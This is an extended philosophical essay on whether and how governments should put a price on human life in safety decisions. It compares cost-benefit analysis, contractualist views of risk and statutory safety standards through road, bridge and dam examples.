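Someone could accept that every safety measure involves a sacrifice and still deny that a death and a quicker journey should be measured on one scale. Greaves distinguishes two versions of this denial. One is *lexical priority*, the view that the option that saves more lives is always better, whatever it costs. A government that believed this would keep spending on ever smaller risks until it had nothing left for schools. Greaves calls the results absurd, and hardly anyone defends them.

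The other version is *incommensurability*. In Greaves's example, a government must choose between three fewer road deaths and an extra £4 million for other public services. If the two options are incommensurable, neither is better, but they are not equally good either. Greaves dismisses the idea as "mere refusal to face up to the issue". That seems too quick, because an official who has to choose can believe that the options have no common measure and still pick one.

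People often rank things without a common scale. Most would rather lose a wallet than a friend, for example. Similarly, an official can be sure that the barrier is worth building at $100,000 and not at $10 billion. Prices in between are harder to judge. The philosopher Joseph Raz's test for such cases is to improve one option slightly and see whether that decides the choice. If three fewer deaths and £4 million were exactly equal, adding £100 to the money would make it the better option. Most people who were torn before would still be torn, which suggests that no exact exchange rate exists.

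The argument from incommensurability, at its most plausible, leaves a band of prices within which reasoning doesn't fix the answer. This does only limited damage to risk analysis, because most of Graham and Vaupel's American measures got the same verdict at any value of life within a wide range. Someone who believes in a band that wide could still accept most of the verdicts. Within the band, a government might pick one figure and stick to it, much as it picks a voting age, because using different figures for different roads saves fewer people for the same money. Officials ought to describe that figure as a convention rather than a discovery.

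Quantities also matter to people who reject any common scale. DeLong, another of the 1981 respondents, imagines two cities that could clean up their air. In one, the clean-up saves a single asthmatic from having to move away, but 1,000 workers lose their jobs. In the other, it saves 1,000 asthmatics from moving, and one worker loses a job. Anyone who asks only whether health or work has more "moral importance" has to treat these cities alike, even though they obviously differ.

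An official who adds up all the costs and benefits can lose the sense that a good decision may still wrong somebody. Nussbaum (2000), in *The Costs of Tragedy*, separates the "obvious question", which is what to do, from the "tragic question", which is whether any available option is free from serious moral wrongdoing. Nussbaum argues that cost-benefit analysis helps with the obvious question but often makes people think it is the only one. Facing the tragic question is useful because it leads people to ask how they could make such choices arise less often.

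Carlson's dams, whose construction killed more people than their flood control would save, are a fair example. A planner who finds that the electricity outweighs the deaths may consider the matter settled, while one who thinks the dead workers had a claim to safe work will look harder at how the next dam gets built. Nussbaum ties the tragic question to citizens' basic entitlements, so how far it applies here depends on whether protection from a fatal accident is one of them. That is much easier to believe of a labourer sent into an unsafe tunnel than of a driver whose risk could have been a fortieth of a microrisk lower. An official can also do the calculation and then ask whether acting on it would wrong anyone.

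### What a price expresses

Steven Kelman, of Harvard's Kennedy School of Government, made the classic case that pricing life damages it in his 1981 essay *Cost-Benefit Analysis*. He compares the analyst's price to a thermometer that changes the temperature of the liquid it is meant to measure. He also tells a story about an economist who retired to a new university town and complained that it was hard to make friends, to which a colleague replied that he should buy one.

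Kelman argues that when people declare something not for sale, they show that they value it for its own sake, encourage others to do so and commit themselves to protecting it. Pricing it reopens the question of its worth each time. If pollsters kept asking how much money people would take for their vote, some would begin to wonder, in weak moments, whether a vote was worth so much. Kelman also recalls John F. Kennedy's promise that America would "pay any price" for liberty. A promise to pay a high price would have been more accurate, but it would have sounded hollow.

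Maclean once offered his wife $50 instead of choosing her a birthday present, $25 for the present and $25 for the time spent shopping. She enjoyed shopping and would have come out ahead, but she did not appreciate the offer. The way people do something can matter to them apart from what they get out of it, and Maclean thinks this is also true of how societies deal with death. Maclean borrows from the sociologist Émile Durkheim the idea that even secular societies need rituals to reaffirm what they hold in common, and sees costly rescues of trapped people as one such ritual. On Maclean's view, a life has intrinsic value, which favours saving as many people as possible, and it is also sacred, which can favour a rescue that costs far more than saving the same number of people elsewhere. Maclean would tolerate "modest levels of inefficiency" for the sake of life's sacredness.

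It is hard to decide how much inefficiency to accept. In the earlier example, choosing the barrier over rumble strips meant eight more deaths. A ritual intended to honour life needs a strong defence if it has that result, especially to the families of those who die. Maclean doesn't deny the value of efficiency and speaks only of "pockets" of waste, so the position limits cost-benefit analysis rather than replacing it.

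Kelman also makes an argument that does not depend on symbols. He says people often take more risks in private than they think right, and may want their government to be more careful with life than they are. Someone can be racially prejudiced and still vote for a law against discrimination. If so, wages in dangerous jobs and sales of safer cars are poor evidence of what citizens want from public policy. Butters, Calfee and Ippolito, three economists among the 1981 respondents, asked how anyone would then find out which trade-off citizens want, and added that any objective method would be part of cost-benefit analysis. They are right that Kelman's argument is a reason to keep asking people, but with different questions. Some of the answers may come from elections rather than surveys, though, and an economist who treats a vote as an error to correct has misunderstood Kelman.

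DeLong replies to the thermometer comparison that people think about money in connection with things they treasure without treasuring them any less. For example, the price of a long-distance call affected how often DeLong phoned a relative. Kelman's examples are also nearly all purchases, of friends, praise or sex, whereas the highway department isn't buying anything from the two drivers. Experiments on taboo trade-offs and the outcry over the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire in rear-end crashes, suggest that people hate to see a life weighed against money. But Kelman needs to show that seeing this makes them care less about life, which doesn't follow.

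Pricing life might be disrespectful even if it changed nobody's attitude, just as an insult is disrespectful even when its target never hears it. Whether it is disrespectful depends partly on what people take a price to mean. Maclean notes that rituals rely on conventions, which differ between groups. Officials who understand the VSL as 25 cents a trip may express no contempt when they use the figure among themselves, but it would be grotesque for them to read it out at an inquest.

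### Who answers for the deaths

The complaint about responsibility mainly concerns how politicians use the number. In *We should not put a value on human life*, a talk written for a Cambridge Union debate, Fabian recalls ministers repeatedly saying during the Covid pandemic that they were following the science. The models they followed contained ethical assumptions about the value of life and the burden of lockdowns. Fabian argues that voters elect politicians to make these judgements, but the politicians wanted a number from the scientists, and the scientists gained power by supplying it.

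This could easily happen with the barrier. A minister who tells a grieving town that the scheme "failed the test" is relying on an engineer's forecast and an official value of life, and may never have thought about either.

DeLong, who writes that "to govern is to choose", makes nearly the opposite accusation, that officials who refuse to calculate are avoiding responsibility because they would rather act in ignorance than know what their choices will do. Butters, Calfee and Ippolito add that an official who claims to be above vulgar calculation can use lofty language to cover a favour to a lobby. Officials can also hide behind a missing number, as critics accused the EPA of doing in its 2026 turbine rule.

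Both kinds of evasion happen, and an abstract argument can't show which is more common. Much depends on the procedure. RAND's list of plans left the choice to the generals, and Graham's "soft" test requires officials to explain why they override a total. A minister who had to give reasons for accepting the total, as well as for overriding it, would find it harder to shift responsibility to the analyst.

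### The case for hiding the choice

Some of these trade-offs may be better left unspoken, a possibility that the American legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt explored in *Tragic Choices* (1978). They examine how societies share out scarce goods and heavy burdens when lives depend on the result. Most of their examples are medical (Kirkus Reviews, 1978). A society has to decide how many dialysis machines to provide, and then which patients will get them. It also has to decide whom to send to war.

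When a society believes both that life is priceless and that people are equal, almost any open rule for deciding who gets scarce life-saving treatment conflicts with one of those beliefs. If life-saving machines go to the highest bidders, money buys life. A committee that picks the most useful citizens ranks people by worth. A lottery treats everyone alike but ignores reasons that most people think matter, such as having small children. Societies therefore disguise the choice, give it to bodies like juries that need not explain their decisions, or change methods when the harm from the old one becomes too obvious.

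There are decent reasons to hide such choices. A belief that life is beyond price probably makes people readier to help strangers and slower to excuse killing, and a government that openly contradicts this useful belief may weaken it. A patient refused a scarce medical machine may also find bad luck easier to bear than an official finding that someone else deserved it more. On the roads, the choice is partly hidden, though nobody planned it that way, because Britain's yearly deaths result from thousands of separate decisions about junctions, speed limits and repairs, and no minister ever formally accepts the total.

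But people cannot object to a policy they do not know about, and a hidden rule is easy to apply unfairly. In Seattle in the early 1960s, an anonymous committee chose which kidney patients would receive dialysis. The journalist Shana Alexander revealed in *Life* magazine in 1962 that its members had considered things like occupation and churchgoing. A village denied a road barrier that would cost $3 million per death prevented has a strong complaint if another road got one at $10 million, but it cannot make that complaint unless someone works out both figures.

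Congress later ended the rationing of dialysis by having the federal government pay for it. Since 1973 the programme has covered all patients with life-threatening kidney disease, and it was costing $3 billion a year for 150,000 patients, or $20,000 each, when The New York Review of Books described it. Three bioethicists whose books the magazine reviewed agreed that the country could not and should not do the same for every disease. Money spent on dialysis could not be spent on other patients, and they had no committee to blame for that.

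Readers differ over what Calabresi and Bobbitt wanted. According to Bioethics Today's *Death Panels*, they argued that officials can make these choices only by hiding them from the public. Yet their book also defends openness, arguing that subterfuge may bring peace for a while, but "honesty permits us to know what is to be accepted". The economist Gordon Tullock, who reviewed the book in 1979, gave a less charitable explanation for the secrecy. According to *Gordon Tullock on avoiding difficult decisions about saving lives*, a blog post about the review, he thought people don't want to face the fact that resources are scarce.

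The case for keeping the price of a life secret is weak for roads and building sites, because governments publish the deaths and the budgets. A journalist can work out the trade-off at any time, and the public will then resent the concealment as well as the price. The case for tact is much better. A highway department can publish its value of a statistical life in a manual without quoting it to the bereaved.

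### A price that nobody set

Defenders of pricing answer nearly everything above with the same argument, that every decision implies a value of life anyway, so officials might as well choose that value carefully. Kelman gives the example of a regulation that saves 100 lives at a cost of $1 billion. On this view, adopting it values each life at $10 million or more.

Kelman answers that this misdescribes how people think. Cost-benefit analysis starts with a rate of exchange between lives and money and calculates the decision from it. A regulator who deliberates considers the 100 lives and the $1 billion and judges that the rule is right, without using a rate of exchange. An analyst can divide one number by the other afterwards, but the result is the analyst's inference, not a judgement that anyone made.

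The inference can also go badly wrong. Suppose a county refuses the barrier at $10 million per death prevented and then pays $12 million per death prevented for a guard rail beside a school. An analyst who treats these figures as prices must conclude that the county values a life at both less than $10 million and at least $12 million, which is impossible. More likely, the barrier would have cut through a wetland, or the councillors care more about children, and dividing cost by deaths prevented attributes these concerns to the value of life. So Kelman is right that an implied value is poor evidence of what officials believe.

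The figure is better evidence of what the councillors' decisions do than of what they had in mind. At the school's cost per death prevented, $60 million prevents five deaths, and at the barrier's it would have prevented six. The councillors may have an excellent reason for choosing to prevent five, but they can give it only if they know they could have prevented six. Once they know, the figure is no longer just an outsider's inference, because at the next meeting they will either act on it or decide not to.

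Kelman accepts that decisions can imply a value for life, but argues that officials should avoid making the figure explicit because doing so may cheapen life. Kelman also accepts "modest efforts" to estimate costs and benefits, and objects only to putting dollar prices on things that nobody trades. An official could therefore still write "two deaths prevented, $20 million", and anyone could rank projects by dividing cost by deaths prevented. Solow accused Kelman of wanting to eat one's cost-benefit analysis and have it too. Their remaining disagreement is narrower than either made it sound, since it concerns only whether the county should write down in advance the most it will spend to prevent a death.

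### What better measurement could change

Greaves describes one way economists can improve the figures. Researchers ask people to compare lives of different length and health, on a scale where death scores 0 and perfect health scores 1. Someone who considers twenty years of blindness as good as ten years of perfect health gives blindness a score of 0.5. The researchers then find out what people pay to cure something minor, such as a headache, and scale that up to the value of a whole life. Broome prefers this method to asking people about tiny risks of death, which they handle badly.

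Anderson could accept that the new figure was perfect and still make the same objection, because it does not depend on the price being inaccurate. A more accurate figure would also leave Nussbaum's tragic question unanswered, and it would not refute the view that no exact rate of exchange exists between a life and a shorter journey. If there is no such rate, a better survey will only measure more precisely what people say when asked for one. The charge of disrespect would mostly remain too, although it would weaken if people came to understand a price on risk as a statement about risk.

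Kelman's thermometer argument is different because it predicts how people behave. So do Fabian's charge that numbers let politicians avoid responsibility and the hope that concealment protects shared values. Someone could test these predictions by observing officials and the public after an agency starts to publish its prices. If agencies that price deaths prevented more of them, and people cared about the victims as much as ever, Kelman's argument would fail. Anderson could still object, but would have to say how many extra deaths a community should accept to avoid treating safety as a purchase.

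## The objection that small gains to many cannot justify a death

Someone could accept dollars as a measure of sacrifice and still object when an official lets the sum of small gains to many people outweigh somebody's death. Futility Closet's *The Evil Deity* describes how Guido Calabresi, co-author of *Tragic Choices*, used to raise this objection with first-year law students. He told them about an evil deity who offers the president any gift that would make life more pleasant, except a way of saving lives. In exchange, the deity will choose a thousand young men and women at random every year to die horribly. Almost all the students refused, and they were shocked that anyone would ask. Calabresi then asked how the gift differed from the car, which at the time killed about 55,000 Americans a year.

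In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Covid-19, the Evil Genius, and How to Think about Societal Risks*, a former student gives an answer thought of many years later. The story makes the listener a central planner who decides whether to kill people. One could equally ask whether people would accept the risk of dying in a crash in order to have cars. With 50,000 deaths a year in a country of 300 million, that risk averages 1 in 6,000 a year, or about 1 in 9,300 at the 2025 death toll. Drivers can also lower their own risk by staying sober and slowing down. The deity's thousand victims would mean an average risk of roughly 1 in 340,000 a year for each American, and most of the students who refused the offer probably ran a much bigger risk by driving.

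The former student claims only that one can look at it this way, not that this way is sounder. Both descriptions are accurate, but philosophers disagree about which should determine what a government may do.

### Speed limits and headaches

In *Comparing Harms*, the philosopher Norcross (1997) argued that people who would refuse to trade a life for small gains to many already accept such trades on the roads. Norcross defends consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on how good its results are. He also defends the monstrous-sounding conclusion that killing one innocent person is permissible if it is the only way to spare enough people another hour of a mild headache.

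One argument that enough headaches can be worse than a death relies on a chain of harms. It would be worse for a great many people to be severely mutilated than for one person to die. It would be worse still for a far larger number to suffer something slightly milder, and so on through broken ankles and sprains to an enormous number of headaches. To break the chain, a critic has to find a harm so bad that one case of it is worse than any number of cases of the next milder harm. Norcross doubts that anyone honestly believes one death is worse than the severe mutilation of everyone in the universe.

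Many philosophers take a middle position called *partial aggregation*, which Francis (2024) describes in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*. On this view, enough lost limbs can outweigh a death, but no number of headaches can, because a headache is too minor to count against a death at all. This matches what most people think about such cases, but it implies a circular ranking. A million broken legs are worse than one death, and ten billion headaches are worse than the broken legs, yet one death is worse than the headaches. Whichever of these harms an official chooses to allow, allowing one of the others would be better. Francis acknowledges the circularity and still finds the view extremely plausible.

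Norcross's argument from speed limits doesn't depend on the chain. A national limit of 50 miles per hour would almost certainly save many American lives each year, and people would lose mostly convenience. Hardly anyone thinks the government has a duty to impose it. Anyone who does think so faces the same question about limits of 40 and 30 miles per hour, and about a ban on private cars. So anyone who accepts faster roads but rejects the killing needs to find a moral difference between them, and Norcross considers eight possible differences.

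Nobody knows which victims a lower speed limit would have saved. Norcross imagines that a disaster has killed almost everyone in New York. One governor has the few survivors rounded up, writes down their names and kills them. Another drops a bomb without finding out who they are. The first acts no worse than the second. Sometimes there may be no fact about who would have lived. Suppose a president decides to spare one of two condemned prisoners and uses a truly random device to choose which, but the vice president unplugs it a minute early and both prisoners die. There is no fact about which of them the vice president killed, yet the act is as bad as killing one. Both examples show that a death is no less bad for being anonymous. But drivers stand to gain from the risk of driving, unlike anyone in these examples.

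Norcross seems to refute the claim that road victims consented to the risk by electing the governments that set speed limits. He points out that only about 39% of eligible Americans voted in the 1994 congressional elections, that speed limits were not a campaign issue, that children cannot vote, and that some victims probably voted for candidates who wanted lower limits. Consent through the choice to drive is a stronger defence, but it doesn't cover children in the back seat, and Norcross adds that many adults can reach a shop or a doctor only by road.

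The victims may also have shared in the benefits. Norcross replies that some are pedestrians, and some breathe the extra exhaust without ever going near a car. That is right, and it matters a good deal for who may complain about a faster road. Norcross also says that curing the victim's own headache before the killing would not make the killing any better. This reply is weaker, because an hour without a headache is not worth certain death, whereas decades of quicker journeys may be worth a small risk.

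Norcross responds to the suggestion that higher speed limits might not kill anyone by imagining a revolver with a thousand barrels, only one of them empty. Making the headache victim play Russian roulette with it is hardly better than shooting them. But the revolver gives one person a 99.9% chance of death, so the example does not cover the roads, where it is nearly certain that somebody will die but each driver's risk is tiny.

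The remaining proposed distinctions are that a government setting a speed limit lets people die instead of killing them, and that it foresees their deaths without intending them. Norcross answers that if killing one person is as bad as letting a hundred die, justifying the killing just requires preventing more headaches. The distinction would rule out the killing altogether only if killing one person were worse than letting everyone on Earth die. Norcross also describes Fred, who is hurrying to catch a train with the only cure for a town's headaches when he passes a drowning baby. If Fred runs on, he neither kills the baby nor intends its death, but most people would still think he had done something dreadful.

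Fred's case is a good test because it leaves out killing and intention and still seems nothing like a speed limit. As in the original killing, one person faces near-certain death and gets nothing in return, whereas a motorist faces a small risk and gets to work sooner. The most promising difference between Fred's case and a speed limit, which Norcross never considers, is whether each person has good reason to accept the risk for their own sake before anyone knows who will die. This difference doesn't justify every speed limit, because pedestrians and children may not have such a reason.

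### Two builders and a million commuters

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave the best-known account of why numbers should not decide such cases. His theory, *contractualism*, holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that no one could reasonably reject. People can reject a principle only because of what it does to them personally, and they cannot combine their complaints. Scanlon imagines that Jones is receiving extremely painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room, and that freeing him would interrupt a World Cup match for millions of viewers. Scanlon thinks the station must free Jones however many people are watching, because no viewer's loss is comparable to his pain.

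Yet Scanlon would allow a company to build new transmitter towers to improve reception, even though some of the workers will probably suffer injuries as bad as Jones's. In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, the legal scholar Fried doubts that Scanlon can consistently hold both positions. Building a bridge raises the same difficulty.

Suppose 500 builders work on a bridge, and each has a 1 in 250 chance of dying on the job. Once it opens, a million commuters will each save ten minutes a day. The expected number of deaths is two, and if accidents are independent, there is about a 13% chance that nobody dies. If the project takes five years, each builder's yearly risk is nearly nine times the American average for construction.

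Over 250 working days the commuters save about 42 million hours a year, as much waking time as 178 people have in forty years. At the American value of a statistical life, the two deaths cost $28.4 million, or $28.40 per commuter. Counting only the first year's savings, that is less than 70 cents per hour saved. Unless the bridge is extremely expensive in other ways, the total favours building it.

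On the ex post version of contractualism, officials judge a policy by the harms they can foresee it causing, as if those harms had already happened. Building the bridge will very probably kill a builder, while going without it would cause each commuter to lose 42 hours a year. The builder's complaint is obviously greater than any one commuter's, and the commuters' complaints can't be added together, because no one person suffers a million delays. On this view, officials therefore may not build the bridge.

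Endörfer (2025) argues in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* that contractualists who take this view can sometimes allow risky activities if the people harmed are compensated. Someone who loses an arm might, with enough money and care, have no decisive complaint, but a builder who is killed cannot be compensated in this way.

Fried objects that the ex post view would forbid nearly everything, because almost any useful activity will eventually kill someone, and that person could have vetoed it. Fried calls this result "moral gridlock", a term from John Broome. Aaron James, a contractualist whom Endörfer quotes, agrees that on the ex post view "complaints of death will always carry the day". One reply is that prohibitions kill people too. If a worker dies building a bridge that later gets an ambulance to hospital in time, someone would have died whether or not the bridge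 was built. But this reply defends only bridges that save lives, so a bridge that merely shortened the drive to work would still be forbidden.

Under the ex post view, the answer also depends on how much activity an official considers at once. On a five-year project with 250 working days a year, the chance that somebody dies on any particular day is about 1 in 625. A foreman who decides each morning whether to open the site can say that probably nobody will die that day. The minister who approves all 1,250 days at once can't say this of the whole project, though the work and the workers are the same. Fried finds the same problem in an argument about speed limits by James Lenman, another contractualist. Lenman thinks one person may go for a drive partly because the risk to others is so small, but he holds governments to a stricter standard when they set speed limits. Fried replies that both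 are considering the same kind of conduct, but the government is considering many drives and the individual only one.

Under the rival ex ante version of contractualism, officials judge a risky policy by each person's prospects before the outcome is known. A complaint about a 1 in 250 chance of death is then only 1/250 as strong as a complaint about certain death.

Johann Frick, the view's leading defender, argues for it with a case described in Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018), in which a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves every child but paralyses one of each child's legs. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, so about a thousand will die. A parent with one child would choose the second vaccine. If that is right for each child taken separately, Frick asks, how could it be wrong for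 all of them together? On the ex post view it is wrong, because a child who dies has a greater complaint than one with a paralysed leg, so doctors would have to use the first vaccine. Frick's argument is powerful because the first vaccine is the worse option for every child beforehand.

The bridge is harder because the builders take the risk and the commuters save the time. At the American value, a 1 in 250 risk of death counts as a loss of $56,800, which is probably more than most commuters would give for ten minutes a day. So a builder who got nothing for the danger could reasonably object. If each builder receives at least $56,800 on top of what a safe job would pay, and takes the work freely, the bridge improves everyone's prospects and nobody has a complaint. That extra pay costs $28.4 million in total, the same sum as before. (The official value comes from much smaller risks, so the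 builders might well demand more.)

### The missing safety nets

Now suppose safety nets would halve each builder's risk, to 1 in 500, and prevent one expected death. The nets would cost $2 million, or $2 per commuter, and the ministry leaves them out to save money.

On a cost-benefit analysis, leaving out the nets is wrong because they would cost $2 million and provide $14.2 million in benefits, but building the bridge without them is still better than building no bridge. On the ex ante view, each builder can reject the plan because the ministry could have greatly improved their prospects for $2 per commuter. Scanlon would permit construction only with adequate precautions and the workers' consent, so leaving out the nets turns a permissible project into one that wrongs the workers. On the ex post view, the bridge is impermissible with or without nets, because even with them there would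 be a 63% chance of at least one death.

It is harder to decide when a precaution costs too much. If the nets cost $20 million, they fail a cost-benefit test. But each commuter would pay only $20, and a builder's 1 in 500 chance of death is clearly a greater burden than losing $20. Even at $1 billion, or $1,000 per commuter, the builder still seems to have the stronger complaint. Comparing people one pair at a time therefore looks extremely demanding when a very large group shares the cost.

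Paying the builders changes this. Instead of spending $20 million on nets, the ministry could give each of the 500 builders an extra $40,000. At the official value, halving the risk is worth $28,400 to each of them, so they would rather have the cash. Once the nets cost more than $14.2 million, higher pay can leave both builders and commuters better off than nets would, so the ex ante view and cost-benefit analysis stop requiring nets at the same price. This supports Fried's charge that contractualists who judge by prospects usually end up aggregating in another way. The two views still differ because the builders' complaint disappears only if they actually receive the money, while a cost-benefit test requires only that the winners could compensate the losers.

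### Known and unknown victims

The ex ante view gives much more protection to people whose names officials know. In another of Frick's cases, a collapse has trapped a miner called Gareth. The mine can spend its money on rescuing Gareth or on safety work that would cut the risk of dying in an accident from 3% to 1% for each of 100 other miners, which should save two lives. Frick would rescue Gareth. If there were only one other miner, everyone would agree that saving a person from certain death matters more than lowering someone else's risk by two percentage points. Adding 99 more miners with the same small risk doesn't strengthen the complaint of any one of them.

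But that reasoning holds however many other miners are at risk. With 1,000 of them, the safety work saves about twenty lives, and each miner's complaint is still weaker than Gareth's. Frick accepts that contractualism goes too far here and says that other moral reasons, such as the effect on people's well-being, must then outweigh it. Francis imagines a lottery that will kill 800 of eight million New Yorkers. On the ex ante view, a government should save one named Californian rather than prevent those deaths, since each New Yorker's risk is only 1 in 10,000. Francis adds that if considerations of well-being can give the right answer in these cases without letting headaches outweigh deaths, it is unclear why anyone needs the ex ante view as well. That seems right when the choice is between saving some lives and saving others. An official who followed Frick's original principle would keep spending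 the safety budget on the most recent emergency.

Rüger objects instead that the ex ante view brings back the kind of aggregation contractualists wanted to avoid. Suppose a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, one made of ordinary glass and 25 of reinforced glass. You must choose whether the villain shoots at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, whose occupants will survive with a slight permanent disfigurement. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists will protect Zeta.

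If the boxes are instead opaque, nobody knows who is in which one. Rüger scores a life in full health at 10, a disfigured life at 9.5 and death at 0. Each hostage's expected score is then 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. On the ex ante view, you should therefore let the person in the ordinary box die, only because you can't see who it is.

The number of hostages matters too. On Rüger's scores, the ex ante view favours protecting the person in the ordinary box when there are 20 hostages but sacrificing them when there are 26, though nobody's injuries have changed. Frick describes this as counting the numbers without aggregating, while Rüger thinks contractualists should find it alarming. A defender of the ex ante view can reply that all 26 hostages, if asked, would tell you to take the gamble, and that it is odd to refuse them for their own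 protection. Overruling a unanimous request from the people at risk needs a strong justification.

In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen (2019) tries to combine the two views by letting people complain about both the harm they suffered and the risk they faced. In the vaccine case, a child with a paralysed leg can complain about the leg and about having faced certain paralysis. A child who dies after taking the riskier vaccine can complain about the death, and about a risk that was only 1 in 1,000. If complaints about risk count heavily enough, the riskier vaccine is permissible. For the mine, Suikkanen adds that Gareth can also complain of losing the assurance, which people count on, that others will come to help. This added complaint is enough to favour rescuing him when the safety work would protect 100 miners, but not when it would protect a million.

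These verdicts are sensible, and it is plausible that people can object to living in danger even if they come to no harm. Someone who survives a stranger's game of Russian roulette has plainly been wronged. But Suikkanen says that we can produce any view about when the larger group should win by choosing how to weight the risk complaints. The ministry therefore can't use the theory to work out how many deaths it may accept for a bridge, because it would first have to decide that and could then choose the weights to fit.

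Many people who accept a risky plan would still insist on rescuing whoever gets into trouble. Frances Kamm, whose cases Fried discusses, thinks a town may let its ambulances speed if this saves five patients for each pedestrian killed, because the policy improves everyone's chances. But she thinks the town may not arrange in advance for the driver not to brake for a pedestrian, even if braking would result in the deaths of five patients on board. By the time the driver would need to brake, a particular person is about to die, and the policy is no longer in that person's interest.

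In the bridge case, this would mean officials may approve the work, knowing that about two people will die, but may not leave a builder trapped in a flooded shaft to keep to the opening date. Fried thinks it is arbitrary for the answer to depend on when someone asks the question. This objection is strong against the ambulance rule, which lets five people die to save one. It is much weaker against the bridge rescue, because the builders would have good reason to insist, before starting work, on being rescued if trapped, and the rescue would delay commuters only briefly.

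### If everyone knew the name

Broome's 1978 puzzle about the crane driver whose death everyone can foresee challenges economists as well as contractualists. The dam kills one worker either way, but the death has a price of $14.2 million while nobody knows who will die, and perhaps no finite price once everyone does. Suppose a sealed envelope on the minister's desk contains the name. The dam passes the cost-benefit test only while the envelope stays sealed, yet it is hard to see why not knowing the name should lower the price of the death.

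Economists usually reply that people have to make choices with the information they have. Nobody knows beforehand who will die on a dam or a road, including the people at risk when they decide which job to take or how fast to drive. Officials who respect those decisions should use the values people reveal before the outcome is known. We don't judge whether a homeowner paid the right price for fire insurance by whether the house later burned down.

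Knowing who will die can also help people prevent the death. If the minister knew that the crane driver was going to die, someone could tell the driver to stay at home. Broome's case requires a victim whom everyone can identify and nobody can protect, which almost never happens on a building site. That rarity makes the puzzle less urgent for practical decisions, but it doesn't explain why the price should depend on what people know.

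Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, suggests treating ignorance of who is already bound to die differently from ignorance of who will be picked at random later. Suppose the government can destroy a deadly comet only by releasing a hazard over California that will kill the one Californian with a particular genetic condition. Nobody knows who that is, but that person is already bound to die if the government goes ahead. Steuwer thinks this person has a full complaint against certain death. If a truly random wheel will instead pick the victim later, nobody is doomed yet, and each Californian has only a small complaint. On this view, it shouldn't matter whether anyone looks inside Broome's envelope, because the person named in it already has a full complaint.

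Steuwer's distinction would often be hard to apply to a bridge. One builder's death may already be settled by a frayed harness, while another's will depend on a gust of wind and a moment's inattention three years from now. No official could sort the two expected deaths into these categories. But the distinction does give officials a reason to inspect the harnesses. Frick holds that doctors may give a vaccine without an expensive test for which children it will fail, provided the limits on their spending are justifiable. By the same reasoning, if an inspection is cheap, the ministry can't use its ignorance to claim that every builder faced only a small risk.

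### Who bears the risk and who gains

The builders' extra pay makes the bridge defensible on the ex ante view, so it matters whether they really receive it. A builder who knows the danger, could get a safer job and chooses the bridge for the money has little to complain about if the ministry has also provided reasonable protection. Someone who takes the job because there is no other work, or who hasn't been told about the 1 in 250 risk, has a stronger complaint. Fried points out that consent alone cannot settle the matter, since we also have to judge whether it was reasonable to ask people to take the risk.

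Pedestrians get no such payment. When a government raises the speed limit on a road through a village, drivers save time and people on foot face more danger. *At Risk with No Benefit* (Waisman 2025) mainly uses examples of industrial pollution, such as a power plant whose fumes drift into a neighbouring state, but the structure is much the same. People who may use none of the plant's electricity face a risk of early death so that its customers and shareholders can benefit.

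Waisman argues that regulators should not use the value of a statistical life to decide how much to protect people who do not benefit from the activity that endangers them. In one of Waisman's examples, a rule costs $12 million and prevents one expected death, which the regulator values at $10 million, so the rule fails the cost-benefit test. The calculation is the same whether the people at risk are the firm's customers or neighbours who gain nothing from it. Waisman thinks the method is easier to defend for dangers that come with a product, because the buyers enjoy the product and tend to pay for making it safer. Neighbours of a polluting plant have made no such bargain. For dangers at work, Waisman would still consider what individuals would pay to reduce their risk, but would not use the standard value.

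Waisman thinks the best justification for imposing such risks is that they belong to a wider practice that also benefits the people in danger. A villager who never drives still eats food that arrives by lorry and may one day need an ambulance. This is a good defence of having roads, but a much less convincing one of letting cars go ten miles per hour faster past the villager's door, because the food would arrive anyway.

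Compensating victims afterwards would help, but the ex ante view has trouble explaining why they are owed compensation. Endörfer imagines Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm to debris from a passing aircraft. Everyone under the flight path had a one in a million chance of such an injury. The airlines could pay $500,000 to each person who is hurt, or 50 cents to everybody at risk and nothing more to Jeb. Both schemes have the same expected value for each person beforehand, so on the ex ante view nobody who is neutral about risk has grounds to prefer the first. Endörfer calls this callous. Most people would prefer the first scheme because it insures them, but Endörfer answers that a large enough payment in advance would change their minds, and Jeb would still have lost his arm and would get no further help.

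Compensation for a death can only go to the family, which makes preventing deaths more important. A highway department could value preventing a death at $14.2 million on a motorway, where most of the people at risk are also saving time, and at a higher figure on a village street, where many are on foot and gain nothing from faster traffic. Waisman's argument supports treating the two roads differently, but it doesn't establish how much higher the second figure should be.

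## Safety targets and legal limits that restrict the trade-off

A highway department that assigns a higher monetary value to deaths on a village street than to deaths on a motorway still uses that value to decide how much protection the villagers get. Under many safety laws, lawmakers instead choose a level of protection, or a rule for finding it, and officials use risk estimates to work out how to reach it. Engineers still count expected deaths and compare designs, but they can't leave a danger in place merely because removing it would cost more than the official value of the benefit.

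### Giving harm priority over benefit

Keating's *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm* compares three standards of precaution. If precautions must only be *cost-justified*, a company spends on safety until the next dollar would prevent less than a dollar's worth of harm. If they must be *feasible*, the company has to keep reducing any significant risk until going further would threaten the long-run survival of the activity. The strictest standard requires a *safe level*, at which no significant risk remains, whatever that costs. The US Congress chose the safe level for pesticide residues on food in 1996, and the feasible level for many dangers at work.

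These standards give different answers for the bridge whose 500 builders each face a 1 in 250 risk of death. Safety nets costing $20 million fail a cost-benefit test. A feasibility standard requires the ministry to buy them, because an extra $20 per commuter wouldn't stop anyone building bridges. The ministry can't offer the builders higher pay instead under that standard. A safe-level standard would probably rule out the bridge, because even with nets each builder would face a 1 in 500 risk, which no regulator would call insignificant.

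Keating thinks it makes sense to take precautions beyond the point where their benefits exceed their costs, because serious harm and ordinary benefit matter in different ways. Death, blindness or the loss of a leg takes away powers that people need for almost anything they might want to do. The value of a benefit depends much more on who gets it. In Keating's example, extraordinary hand-eye coordination is essential to a top tennis player but largely wasted on a law professor. The law already treats harm and benefit differently, since it can punish you for breaking a neighbour's arm but can't force you to do the neighbour a favour.

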